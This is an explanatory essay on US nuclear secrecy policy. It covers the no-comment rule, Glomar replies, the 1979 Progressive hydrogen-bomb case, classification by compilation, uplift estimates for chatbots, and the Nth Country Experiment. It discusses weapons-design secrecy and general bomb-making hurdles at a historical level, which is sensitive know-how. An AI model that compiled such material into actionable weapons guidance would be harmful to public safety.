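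That calculation assumes one answer per claim, but outsiders can ask more than once. Suppose a reporter asks ten officials about the same claim, and each independently denies a false claim a quarter of the time and never comments on a true one. All ten would stay silent about a false claim only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so if all ten did stay silent, the reporter could put the chance that the claim was true at about 82%. Real officials do not act independently, and many would refuse to comment on principle, so the true figure would be lower. But the example shows why the Department would not want thousands of employees each deciding which falsehoods to deny.

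Because of this caution, the Department leaves false claims uncorrected. A mistaken story about the danger from a weapons plant can frighten people living nearby for years. A mistaken technical claim can spread from book to book until it looks like common knowledge. The Department may benefit when an error misleads a bomb-builder, but the same error misleads everyone else, including members of Congress who lack access to the correct answer.

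Officials can also correct an error by declassifying the truth and publishing it. The National Research Council recommended releasing important facts in summary form, without waiting for reviewers to clear every document that contained them. If anyone seriously doubted the summary, an outside board could check it against the classified originals. Publication can also bring benefits that a chance remark would not. In late 1994 the Department released information on American nuclear tests that had until then been secret, and in July 1996 Russia published a list of Soviet tests whose foreword cited the American release. The Openness Advisory Panel counted this as a gain for security.

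Declassification is slow, though, as the case of China and the W88 warhead showed. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter Secrecy News for many years, and others have complained about the delay. A false rumour may cause harm long before officials decide whether they can release the facts that would refute it.

### What the public loses

The claim that silence harms the public less than disclosure would is the hardest to test, because a fair comparison would require access to the secrets. But some of the harms of secrecy are on record. When Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began her campaign for openness in December 1993, she revealed that the government had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret, including some that had released radiation into the environment. Until then, a cleared scientist who knew of a secret test could not confirm the suspicions of people living downwind.

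The 1995 committee, whose review the Department had requested, warned in the chapter from the National Academies Press that classification can be a "refuge for scoundrels", because officials might use it to hide imprudent, unethical or illegal acts. It wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever argued for secrecy.

A leak can also limit a government's choices, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. Before Senator Johnson's blunder, a handful of officials and scientists were debating in secret whether to build the weapon, which some of them regarded as an instrument of genocide. The leak accidentally opened that debate to the public. Wellerstein argues that it probably left President Truman little choice but to approve the bomb, since the public and Congress strongly favoured it once they knew of it. He calls this "the power of selective information release in a regime of secrecy". When Truman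 announced his decision in January 1950, he also secretly ordered that no more official information on the subject be released without his approval.

Defenders of the policy can point to the ban on classifying information to conceal wrongdoing or embarrassment, and to the Department's exception for public health and safety. They can also cite an asymmetry that the 1995 committee described as a "ratchet effect". Officials can later release information they wrongly kept secret, but they can't recall information they wrongly released. Likewise, a scientist who has stayed silent can still comment later, but can't take back a confirmation.

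The ratchet is a good reason for caution in any single case. Over thousands of cases, as the committee pointed out, it is also a reason to expect too much secrecy, because officials will keep choosing the error they can undo, which is withholding too much, and may never undo it. People outside the system cannot distinguish prudent silence from self-serving silence.

An independent body with access to the secrets could ease this problem without anyone publicly commenting on a particular claim. In the 1997 draft, the Department of Energy expected its Openness Advisory Panel to assure the public that classification decisions were valid when officials could not fully explain them. The Secretary of Energy abolished the panel's parent board in May 2006, and the Department did not bring the panel back when it revived the board in 2010. The 2018 revision of the Code of Federal Regulations then deleted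 the requirement for such a panel. It also dropped a yearly report on how the rules were working, because only one person had asked to see it since 1997.

Few people seem to have contested the no-comment rule itself. The Department received only one relevant comment on the 2018 revision, about the deadline for appeals in records cases. Critics have mostly objected to how much information is classified, and that objection is compatible with the argument for silence about whatever remains classified. At the Department's public consultations in the mid-1990s, historians, environmentalists and other participants pressed for much more openness but generally agreed that the Department should keep protecting critical weapon designs. Many of them favoured "high fences" around a few truly sensitive subjects. The no-comment rule would then cover less, and this would probably help public debate more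 than allowing comment on the remaining secrets. Weighing openness against secrecy still requires judgement because, as the 1995 committee acknowledged, some of the factors "cannot be quantified or evaluated with confidence".

### Glomar replies and official acknowledgement

People often confuse the no-comment rule with the "Glomar" reply, in which an agency will "neither confirm nor deny" that it has certain records. The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that such an answer could be lawful but required the agency first to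 justify its position publicly in as much detail as possible.

Agencies use Glomar replies to answer some requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. One exemption covers information that another statute protects, including Restricted Data. In an ordinary refusal, the agency admits that it has the records and withholds them. As the National Research Council explains, the agency must give written reasons, and the requester can appeal and then sue. An agency gives a Glomar reply when even admitting that the records exist would reveal a secret.

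The no-comment rule concerns material the public already has, such as a published book. The open questions are whether a passage in it is accurate and whether it is classified. The rule binds employees as well as the Department, and a reporter who is told "no comment" has no refusal to appeal. The no-comment rule and the Glomar reply both rely on using the same response when there is a secret to protect and when there isn't. An agency that gave the Glomar reply only when it had records would in effect confirm that they exist, so it must sometimes give the same reply when it has none.

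The official acknowledgement doctrine limits what agencies can withhold after the government has officially disclosed information. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the same appeals court set out three conditions under which a requester can obtain information that would otherwise be exempt. The information must be as specific as what the government released earlier, it must match that release, and the release must have been official and documented. Newspaper reports and leaks do not qualify, however numerous or convincing. Official statements can also defeat a Glomar reply. In 2013 the court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had already discussed the strikes in public.

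This gives the government a legal reason for silence in addition to the one about weapon-builders, since a careless official statement may help a requester win the release of records. But the doctrine and the no-comment rule cover different conduct. A weapons engineer who nods when a reporter reads out a figure has made no official, documented disclosure, so a court would probably give the nod no weight in a records case. The nod is still a comment under the Department's definition, because the reporter now knows which figure to believe.

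## When official action confirms a claim: the 1979 hydrogen bomb case

In March 1979 the Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author had no security clearance, and the government's policy of not commenting on outsiders' guesses was already about thirty years old. *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces the policy to the first years of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission usually left such guesses alone, but not always consistently. It sometimes had "no comment" on one paragraph of a text but not on another. *United States v. Progressive* is the best-known case in which the policy failed completely.

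### The burned magazines of 1950

The Commission had learned much earlier that deletions can attract attention. In the spring of 1950, *Scientific American* ran a series on the hydrogen bomb. Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work, wrote the first article, and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote the second. The Commission had just ordered its staff to keep quiet about the subject, and it demanded cuts to Bethe's article after printing had begun. The magazine stopped the presses and burned 3,000 copies. The Press' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reported the news in New Zealand within a day of publication. According to Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), the editor, Gerard Piel, said the deleted statements included information already in print.

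Piel seems to have been right. Wellerstein, who found the censored draft in the National Archives, calls the deleted passages "extremely banal" and notes that Ridenour had made one of the same basic points a month earlier. But Ridenour was giving an outsider's opinion. Wellerstein explains that the Commission objected to Bethe making the same point because a foreign government could infer from it that Los Alamos had looked for an easier route to the bomb and failed to find one.

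The Commission was therefore right that a statement's source can matter as much as its content. But it overlooked that people with inside knowledge also reveal something when they burn a print run. Anyone who heard about the burning could compare Bethe's published article with Ridenour's and look for what was missing.

### How Morland put the article together

Howard Morland, a former air force pilot with an economics degree, was a freelance writer and an opponent of nuclear weapons. In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned him to write about nuclear secrecy. He wanted to show that the bomb was an ordinary industrial product, and later he also wanted to provoke a court test of the Atomic Energy Act.

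Morland (2005) describes how he worked by guessing and checking. He took the unclassified tours at six of the seven factories that made hydrogen bomb components, on a travel allowance of $500. He compared encyclopaedia articles that contradicted each other, sketched a design that might reconcile them, and looked for people who might react to it. Officials' reactions were sometimes unhelpful. For example, the Department classified his questions about plutonium production after a congressman sent it a list of them.

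Morland made his breakthrough at Los Alamos in November 1978, at the end of an interview with a veteran of the wartime Manhattan Project. He started to take out his latest sketch, decided it was probably wrong, and instead showed the man a published diagram and asked if he could add some detail. The veteran pointed to one spot and said that something would have to go there. "It all came to me in a flash," Morland recalled. He then showed the veteran a second published drawing, and the veteran remarked that designers no longer used one of the parts in it. Morland took this to mean that the part had been real.

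The veteran was only trying to help with a picture from a reference book, and Morland does not say how much the veteran knew about later weapons. If he still had access to secrets, both remarks would be comments under the Department's present definition, whatever he intended. The second remark may also have misled Morland, who later put the supposedly obsolete part back into his diagram.

The government told the appeals court that Morland could write accurately only because someone with access had given him "significant guidance" (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). Morland and his editors insisted that he had used public information. His later account partly supports both sides, since he got most of the pieces from public sources but learned how to connect them from a veteran's gesture.

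### From a request for comment to an injunction

In February 1979 the magazine sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory that does not design weapons. None of them then had any secret information about how hydrogen bombs work. In *Born Secret*, their book about the case, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall finding both serious errors and plausible ideas in the draft. They could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams resembled real warheads. Their account is useful because it shows how well competent outsiders could judge the draft before any official had commented.

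Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the editors not to publish and then passed it to the Department. In early March the editors sent officials the final version and asked them to check its accuracy. Officials telephoned and then visited the magazine to object that the article contained classified data, although they could have declined to comment. When the editors would not back down, the government sued on 8 March.

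Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which barred publication of the disputed material while the case went on. Warren (1979) wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that, to his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

### What the court papers gave away

Outsiders learned from the lawsuit that the article contained something secret that the government considered important, but not what it was, and the article mixed good guesses with bad ones. But the government had to persuade a judge that publication would do grave harm, and its witnesses made part of that argument in public.

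Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, swore that the classified material in the article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of the weapon. Brown was a physicist who had directed Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory. Jack Rosengren, a government weapons consultant, went further and swore that Morland had come closer than any previous publication to identifying the design used in the American stockpile. The Argonne physicists had been unable to settle that question a month earlier.

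Rosengren may have exaggerated. Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapon designer who gave evidence for the magazine, thought the article was more likely to mislead a would-be designer than to help one. A foreign reader who believed the whole affidavit might therefore have trusted some of Morland's mistakes. But Kidder did not dispute that the article's central idea was correct.

The Department also revealed information through what it censored. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, had submitted two affidavits for the magazine. Officials classified one but left the other public, with its list of references and page numbers, although the magazine's lawyer had pointed out the problem. They later released the classified affidavit with only the page numbers removed. Anyone who compared the two lists could see which pages the government did not want people to read.

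Other exchanges took place in secret. The magazine's lawyers had obtained clearances and could not tell their clients what they learned. On 21 March one of the lawyers, Earl Munson, named in a classified brief three concepts that seemed to worry the government. The next day the Department's classification director agreed that there were three but corrected the list. He kept one item, merged the other two into a vaguer and more accurate description, and added one that Munson had not thought secret. His reply showed where Munson was right and where he was wrong. This did no harm while the papers stayed secret, but Morland read redacted copies in September.

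### The Argonne complaint

In April 1979 the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, whose subcommittee dealt with nuclear proliferation, to complain that the government's affidavits had disclosed sensitive information. The physicists had noted in a public affidavit that Morland's diagrams resembled some older published ones. This revealed little while nobody knew whether Morland was right. Once Brown and Rosengren had vouched for his accuracy, a reader could conclude that the older diagrams were close to the truth too.

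Postol had noticed the danger in March and raised the alarm through Munson, but the Department's classification director showed no interest in recovering the papers. The *Washington Post* soon published them. When Glenn's staff forwarded the physicists' letter to the Department several weeks later, officials classified it. The Department's security chief told editors at the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, that he could not explain the classification "because you are not cleared to know". The newspaper printed the letter anyway. Seven newspapers eventually carried it, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an entry on Middle Tennessee State University's website about the First Amendment.

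*Born Secret* is the complainants' own account, so it is not neutral, but the affidavits it quotes bear out the central charge. The government also conceded to the court that its secret filings were more sensitive than the magazine's because they gave "official confirmation of certain concepts". By the same reasoning, the public affidavits were more sensitive than they needed to be. The officials' reasons for releasing them are harder to establish. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that officials were trying to win the case by making the article look more dangerous, but they admit that carelessness would also explain the release.

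They also suggest that Brown could have sworn instead that the article described some principles, "in part correct and in part incorrect". Readers could still have inferred from this statement and the lawsuit that at least one secret in the article was true, so the view that it would have confirmed nothing is too generous. The statement would not have revealed which parts were right, but a judge might well have found it too weak to justify censoring a magazine.

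### The Hansen letter and Morland's corrections

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. He submitted the entries to the Department for clearance, and the first design that officials classified would win.

In August 1979 he described his own design in an eighteen-page letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The letter also accused prominent scientists of leaking secrets and going unpunished. The Department classified the letter and obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, but on 16 September another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day, arguing that the secret was now public.

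Dropping the case over Hansen's letter was one more confirmation, since the government was in effect declaring that the letter contained what it had been trying to keep out of Morland's article. The letter had obvious errors, according to Morland, and its publication may have been mostly an excuse. By then an American Civil Liberties Union researcher had found a highly sensitive weapons report, declassified by mistake, on an open library shelf, and the *Chicago Tribune* was preparing to defy the government over Hansen's letter. Wellerstein thinks officials wanted to end the case before an appeals court ruled against them.

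*The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in its November 1979 issue and ran a full page of Morland's corrections a month later. During the case, Morland had noticed that the two sides kept arguing about errors in his description, so he began a list of possible errors. He also drew on a magazine article, an anonymous envelope, the misplaced weapons report and Hansen's letter. From the redacted court papers he learned that a part he had thought incidental had a real function, and that he had described one of the main processes incorrectly. He concluded that some of the ideas the government had spent six months suppressing "were wrong anyway".

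Morland is the only source for this account of how he corrected himself, and the people who know whether he got it right are not allowed to say. But the case gave his work an authority it could not have earned otherwise. His article became the standard public picture of the weapon, "apparently validated by the government's interest in the case", as Wellerstein writes.

### The government's dilemma

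The government had serious reasons to act. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950, swore in evidence for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's manuscript and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. Government lawyers accepted that some of the information was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

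Warren found this persuasive. He wrote that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys", though it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had left a basic idea out of its equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year. The Argonne physicists drew the opposite lesson from the same history, because researchers in four countries had independently worked out the correct formula at least six times. The deciding point for Warren was that he could later undo a mistaken injunction, while mistakenly refusing one might contribute to a nuclear war.

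Kidder suspected that Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the evidence, and proposed that they debate the question by letter. Their ten letters, published in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* (Bethe and Kidder, 2002), contain the best arguments on both sides. Kidder argued that any government seriously interested in learning about hydrogen bombs would have a competent study group collect the relevant public articles and work out what they implied when read together. Bethe doubted that creative scientists read so widely. He wrote that the earlier disclosures were a "slow leak" and that Morland's article would be a "blow-out". He also noted that France had taken a long time to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Kidder replied that there could have been many other reasons for that.

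On 14 May Bethe conceded that the lawsuit had given other countries an incentive to look into hydrogen bombs, but he asked whether the government should let anyone publish a major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder replied on 8 June that it should not, if the secret was really major and really secret. He added that if the government lost this case, however, it would have done better "to permit publication without comment".

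In his last note, handwritten and undated, Bethe wrote that Kidder was right about two of the documents he had sent. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but Bethe may have been accepting only the narrow factual points Kidder had made about those two documents in his previous letter. Bethe still disagreed with Kidder about France.

### Why silence has to cover actions

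Following Kidder's advice would have had a drawback for the government, because the article would have appeared in the spring and some readers abroad might have taken it seriously. But like the Argonne physicists in February, those readers would have had a plausible drawing and no way to tell which parts to believe.

Officials cannot avoid the problem by suing over false articles as well as true ones. A court will restrain a publisher only if the government shows that publication would do serious harm, and the government could not honestly show that for a harmless mistake. The government must therefore be selective, and its choice of targets is informative even if no official answers questions.

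Even an order not to discuss a subject can show that it is secret. In 1976 a Soviet physicist lectured openly in the United States about fusion research that American laboratories treated as classified. Officials in Washington telephoned the laboratories and urged their staff to be noncommittal about it. The journal *Science* reported the calls, so its readers learned that the lecture had touched on a secret. Kidder followed the rule more carefully when a German scientist described a classified approach to him and asked what his institute should do about it. Kidder declined to comment on the idea and gave only general advice, though the German already knew that the approach was classified in America.

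The Department can still choose how far to take a dispute. In 2015 it asked Ken Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, to cut about a tenth of his history of the project. Unlike Morland, Ford had signed secrecy agreements, so the government had a stronger legal claim on him. He refused and published the full text. Wellerstein, who had helped him with his sources, saw nothing in it that looked secret and thought the Department objected because an insider was saying it. Wellerstein expected no prosecution, partly because a trial would probably reveal even more of what the Department considered sensitive. The *New York Times* reported the demand for cuts, which probably sold some books, but no Secretary of Defense had to swear that Ford's account was correct.

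## Accurate, classified and dangerous: three separate questions

The lawyers in the *Progressive* case argued about three separate questions: whether Morland's account of the bomb was accurate, whether it was classified and whether it would help anyone build one. Accuracy depends on physics, and an investigator can test it by calculation or experiment. Officials decide whether a claim is classified, and the law presumes it is secret until they do. Danger depends on who reads the claim and what else they have. Each property is evidence of the others, but often weak evidence.

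| Claim | Accurate? | Classified? | Help to a weapon-builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date and place of an American nuclear test | Yes | No | None |
| How civilian plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel | Yes | Generally no | Considerable, for a state with reactors |
| The full design of a retired warhead, read by someone with no plutonium or enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
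| A wrong figure in an amateur's bomb design | No | Often yes | Little, unless a correction comes with it |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information about the plutonium process, called reprocessing, is presumed unclassified unless it reveals secret production rates or inventories. Civilian industry also uses reprocessing, and officials have to weigh the benefits of publication as well as the risks. Classification status is therefore a poor guide to danger, even when officials apply the rules perfectly.

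Wrong figures can be secret because the legal definition covers "all data" on weapon design and makes no exception for mistakes. In 1967 two weapons physicists reviewed a bomb design by outsiders and reported that their laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the design's numbers. The Department of Energy has released the sentence about the disagreement but blacked out the figures. Withholding even wrong figures makes some sense, because a reader who sees one beside an expert's objection learns what to avoid.

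### Uplift and who gets it

Uplift is the usual measure of danger in discussions of AI. It means how much a tool increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what that person could do without it:

uplift = P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool)

Both probabilities are for the same person, with the same money, skills and access to libraries. If a chatbot gives that person a correct and alarming answer they would have found in a textbook the same afternoon, the uplift is close to zero. A convincing wrong answer can make the uplift negative.

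To get a nuclear weapon, a person needs fissile material, a sound design and the ability to make the device. This example assumes that the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each one, and that a chatbot improves only the chance of getting a sound design. The numbers below are invented.

| User | Gets material | Sound design, without and with chatbot | Can make it | Overall, without and with chatbot |
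|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01% | 1%, 30% | 1% | 1 in 100 million, 30 in 100 million |
| Well-funded group with trained physicists | 1% | 40%, 60% | 30% | 0.12%, 0.18% |
| State programme | 80% | 95%, 96% | 90% | 68.4%, 69.1% |

The chatbot makes the novice thirty times as likely to succeed, but the novice's chance is still negligible. It makes the state only about 1% more likely to succeed, but this is the largest absolute gain, about 0.7 percentage points. It could therefore be true both that a model multiplies novices' chance of success by thirty and that it hardly helps them. The formula also leaves out time, which a state would care about. A chatbot might still save a year for a programme that was going to succeed anyway.

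Officials draw a similar distinction when deciding whether to classify new information. They consider whether publishing it would "significantly" assist an adversary, but the criterion for terrorists omits the word "significantly". On a literal reading, a smaller amount of help counts if the reader is a terrorist.

Resources and motivation matter as well. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) cites the political scientist John Mueller, who noted that al-Qaeda reportedly set aside $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. A group with that budget could not have obtained a nuclear weapon, whatever it was told about warheads.

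### When a model's answer could be a secret

Officials might consider a chatbot's answer classified as a whole, even if every fact in it comes from a lawful public source. One of two ways the regulation provides for this is classification by association, which applies when two or more unclassified facts, "combined in a specific way", produce a classified statement. For example, one newspaper might report that a certain unit guards nuclear bombs, and another that the unit has moved to a certain base. Together the reports may reveal where the bombs are.

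In classification by compilation, a large number of similar unclassified items may become worth protecting because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness", rather than any particular link between them. A hundred scattered mentions of deliveries to a weapons plant might be harmless separately but show the plant's output when someone lists them by date. When officials classify a document for this reason, they never mark individual paragraphs as secret. If a model's answer compiled facts in this way, its developer could not make it safe by deleting one secret sentence, because no single sentence would be secret.

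Language models are good at gathering scattered statements, removing duplicates and putting the rest in order. But a compilation is useful to a weapon-builder only if its contents are mostly right, and a model that can't tell good sources from bad may produce one that looks complete but misleads its reader.

Inside the government, a trained reviewer can classify a compilation if a guide covers the subject, and the Director of the Office of Classification decides if none does. Under section 1045.90, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and they cannot delegate the decision. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001) reports that the Department adopted this restriction after public-interest groups had criticised the idea of classifying private information. It adds that if a citizen scribbled a weapon design on a napkin,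 the government could hypothetically claim a right to seize it.

The Department first used the procedure in June 2001, for a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had developed the method, and the American enrichment company USEC had acquired it. Secrecy News reported that the government had not classified information from outside its own programmes in this way for more than twenty years. The owners did not contest the decision. The method was apparently sound and commercially valuable, since it promised cheaper fuel for power plants, but it became Restricted Data because it could also have made it easier to enrich uranium for weapons.

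This procedure is hard to apply to a chatbot's answers. The rule covers information generated by "persons in the United States", which would include an American AI company but, as worded, not a foreign company running its model abroad. The rule doesn't specify whether the company or the user who typed the question has generated the answer. If the company was working under a government contract at the time, section 1045.90 would not apply, and the ordinary officials could presumably decide.

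Another provision, section 1045.125, requires anyone who generates material that may contain Restricted Data, and who intends to release it publicly, to have the Department review it first. A literal reading could require a developer to submit answers about weapons for review before users saw them, which is hardly possible for a service that replies in seconds. It is also doubtful how far the government could enforce this duty against people who have never had access to secrets, because the 1979 case ended before an appeals court could rule on the Act's reach.

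The Secretary would have a further reason to hesitate, because even the public notice of a decision can reveal something about the information. The 2001 notice revealed that the information concerned an innovative process for enriching uranium. A similar notice about a chatbot would reveal that the model had produced something worth classifying, and its users could look for it. So the status of most chatbot answers about weapons will probably stay undecided.

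### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, then called the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, began testing whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible nuclear weapon design using only public information. Officials were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would next get the bomb. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the operating rules, which required the design to have a "militarily significant yield". The rules did not define this yield, except that a small number of such weapons should have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations.

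The designers were David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who all received their doctorates in 1964, in branches of physics far from weapons. Dobson and Pipkorn started part-time in May 1964. Selden, an army officer, joined full-time in March 1965. Before his job interview he tried to learn all he could about nuclear physics, and he was puzzled that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew. He later realised that the laboratory wanted people who knew very little. Pipkorn left the project in 1966, and the other two finished it.

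The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took two and a half. Much of it was part-time, so the total came to about three person-years. Almost half of that went into the final report and other documentation, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969).

The three had security clearances, although they were meant to see no secrets during the exercise. Anything they worked out about weapons would itself be Restricted Data, so their notebooks had to be classified from the start, before anyone could know whether the ideas were any good.

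The laboratory's experts then had to help without giving anything away. The designers could ask for calculations or experiments, but they had to specify in writing exactly what they wanted. A committee of weapons experts also replied in writing, to prevent "such well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Dobson and colleagues compare the committee to a New Englander who tells a tourist that a road does go to Boston, but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

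Even so, working among weapons designers gave the three some unwanted hints. They kept a record of the buildings they had entered, the conversations they had walked away from and an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk that they decided not to ask about. They noted that none of the remarks they recorded would have counted as a leak from someone ignorant of weapons. The remarks were informative only because the speakers knew the answers, which is also the reasoning behind the no-comment policy.

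The experiment left out most of what makes a bomb hard to get. Under the rules, the designers were to assume that any material could be made in any shape, and they did not have to obtain plutonium. According to estimates in a separate appendix, a reactor and plants to produce it would cost about $60 million, in dollars of the time, and about $10 million a year to run. The weapons factory would need about 400 more staff.

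### How the laboratory judged the design

The designers could have submitted a simpler kind of bomb much sooner, but they chose the harder of the two kinds used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more appealing. They delivered their report in December 1966, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. Nobody built or exploded a bomb. The laboratory's weapons physicists made their own calculations and gave the designers results as if a test had taken place.

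Frank includes a critique by two of these physicists, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain. They disagreed with two of the numbers, wrote that the designers' confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted", and said that another point called for predicting the yield conservatively. They also doubted that a real government would have let its scientists choose a design because it was interesting, since the government would probably have wanted quick results.

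The museum may be reading too much into a few surviving sentences when it concludes from this that the reviewers had little confidence in the experiment's success. A reviewer would also rightly call the designers' confidence unwarranted if their bomb exploded with half or twice the yield they predicted. The passages that would show the size of the error are missing, as are the experiment's main findings. Frank's preface summarises the conclusions in two statements, but declassification reviewers removed both.

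### "Anyone can design a bomb"

The Department partly declassified this report in 1995, after a records request by the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington. The experiment became widely known only in 2003, when two journalists interviewed Dobson and Selden, and the Archive put the report online. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003), which introduced the online release, notes that the Department had withheld the whole bibliography of public works the designers had used.

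The usual interpretation dates from then. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) states that three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026) concludes that any country with access to a library, machined metal and electronics could do the same.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objected that nobody outside the government knew whether the design would have worked. In the released text, only the designers themselves expressed confidence in it. The best other evidence was Dobson's memory, decades later, of a last presentation at Livermore. He said that James Frank, a senior weapons designer who had edited the report, told the pair afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.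 Wellerstein pointed out that the phrase is vague, even if Dobson remembered it correctly. He guessed that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with roughly fifteen for the Hiroshima bomb. Experienced designers trust their calculations because they have adjusted them against many real explosions, but the three physicists had no explosions to check theirs against.

This is a good objection to citing the experiment as proof, but a weaker argument that the design failed, and Wellerstein did not claim that it had. He also noted that whether a design is good enough depends on its purpose. A terrorist might be satisfied with an explosion far too small for an army, so a design could fall short of the experiment's goal and still be dangerous. But he thought a group with such a modest aim would be unlikely to attempt such a complicated design.

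### What the 2025 release adds

In January 2025 the National Security Archive (2025) published a second set of papers. The main addition was the 1969 report on the months after the hypothetical test, when Dobson and Selden toured government offices presenting their work in the style of a television news programme. Reviewers had blacked out most of the report, but it contains some evidence that Wellerstein did not have in 2012.

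Frank introduced the briefings by telling officials that two facts were unclassified. The laboratory had carried out the experiment using only unclassified sources, and the experiment had succeeded. Almost any further detail was secret. The report also describes a small party in April 1967, at which the committee gave the designers a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The party celebrated "N = 6"; China had become the fifth nuclear power in 1964. A State Department official who had attended one briefing wrote in an invitation to a later one that the three designers had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design".

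These papers make it harder to claim that there is no evidence the experiment succeeded. People who had access to the classified results called it successful at the time, so the claim no longer rests on one man's memory. But they aren't independent witnesses, because Frank made both the 1969 statement and the remark that Dobson remembered, and the State Department official had apparently learned of the result from the laboratory's own briefing. The word "successful" is also vague, because nobody had defined a militarily significant yield.

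The papers also seem to conflict with Dobson's story. In the National Security Archive's account, which is based on the interviews, the designers did not learn whether their bomb could work until after the final briefing in 1968. But according to the 1969 report, the laboratory gave them the test results in April 1967. Both accounts could be true if the earlier results were bare measurements and Frank later explained what they meant. Or Dobson may have misremembered when he found out. Either way, the remark was somewhat less of a revelation than later retellings suggest.

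After the tour, Selden joined the laboratory's group that designed fission weapons. In March 1969, after almost six months there, he wrote an epilogue on how the experiment looked to him by then. The public can read his introduction, but reviewers withheld almost everything after it. This omission is especially unfortunate because Selden was probably the only person who had first attempted the design without secrets and then learned how professionals did it. Reviewers also withheld the designers' answer to whether any public document had been particularly misleading.

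Some of the deletions seem hard to justify as a way to stop people from building bombs. The National Security Archive has appealed. It suspects that reviewers removed the choice of bomb type and the reasons for it, although both appear in the summary report. In Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein said it felt "rather silly" to censor the report so heavily, when the experiment's point was that secrecy would not stop even a country with only three physicists from designing a weapon. He was more interested in whether the three had taken the same route as the wartime scientists than in their finished design, but that information is also missing.

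On the present evidence, the three physicists probably did design something that would have exploded, though outsiders can't estimate its yield. That doesn't mean anyone could do it. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested that they would not. These three, he said, were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they had Livermore's computers and some of its best staff to carry out their calculations. He also rejected the popular idea that the secret of the bomb could be handed to another country on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he thought, but the understanding behind them was much harder to transfer. Historians call this understanding tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues.

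### A baseline with a secret grade

The Nth Country Experiment resembles a modern uplift study. The users were three recent graduates, the tool was the open literature, and the graders were professional weapons designers who knew the correct answers. But the laboratory had no comparison group, such as a similar team given a few classified hints. The experiment therefore measured only how well skilled people could do without secrets, which is one of the two results needed to calculate uplift.

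That half would be valuable now as a baseline for chatbots. If three good physicists could reach a working design using libraries and 1960s computers, a chatbot can add little to such people's chance of success at that stage, although it might save them much of the time. If their design had a fatal flaw, a model that spotted it could make a large difference. The word "successful" suggests that the design would have worked, but the numbers needed to confirm this are still classified. An outsider who wants to use the experiment as evidence about AI has to trust the official verdict without seeing the criteria, the assessed design or the assessors' reasons. Anyone who tests a chatbot on the same subject today and wants outsiders to believe the result faces much the same difficulty.

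## What open tests of AI models can show about nuclear answers

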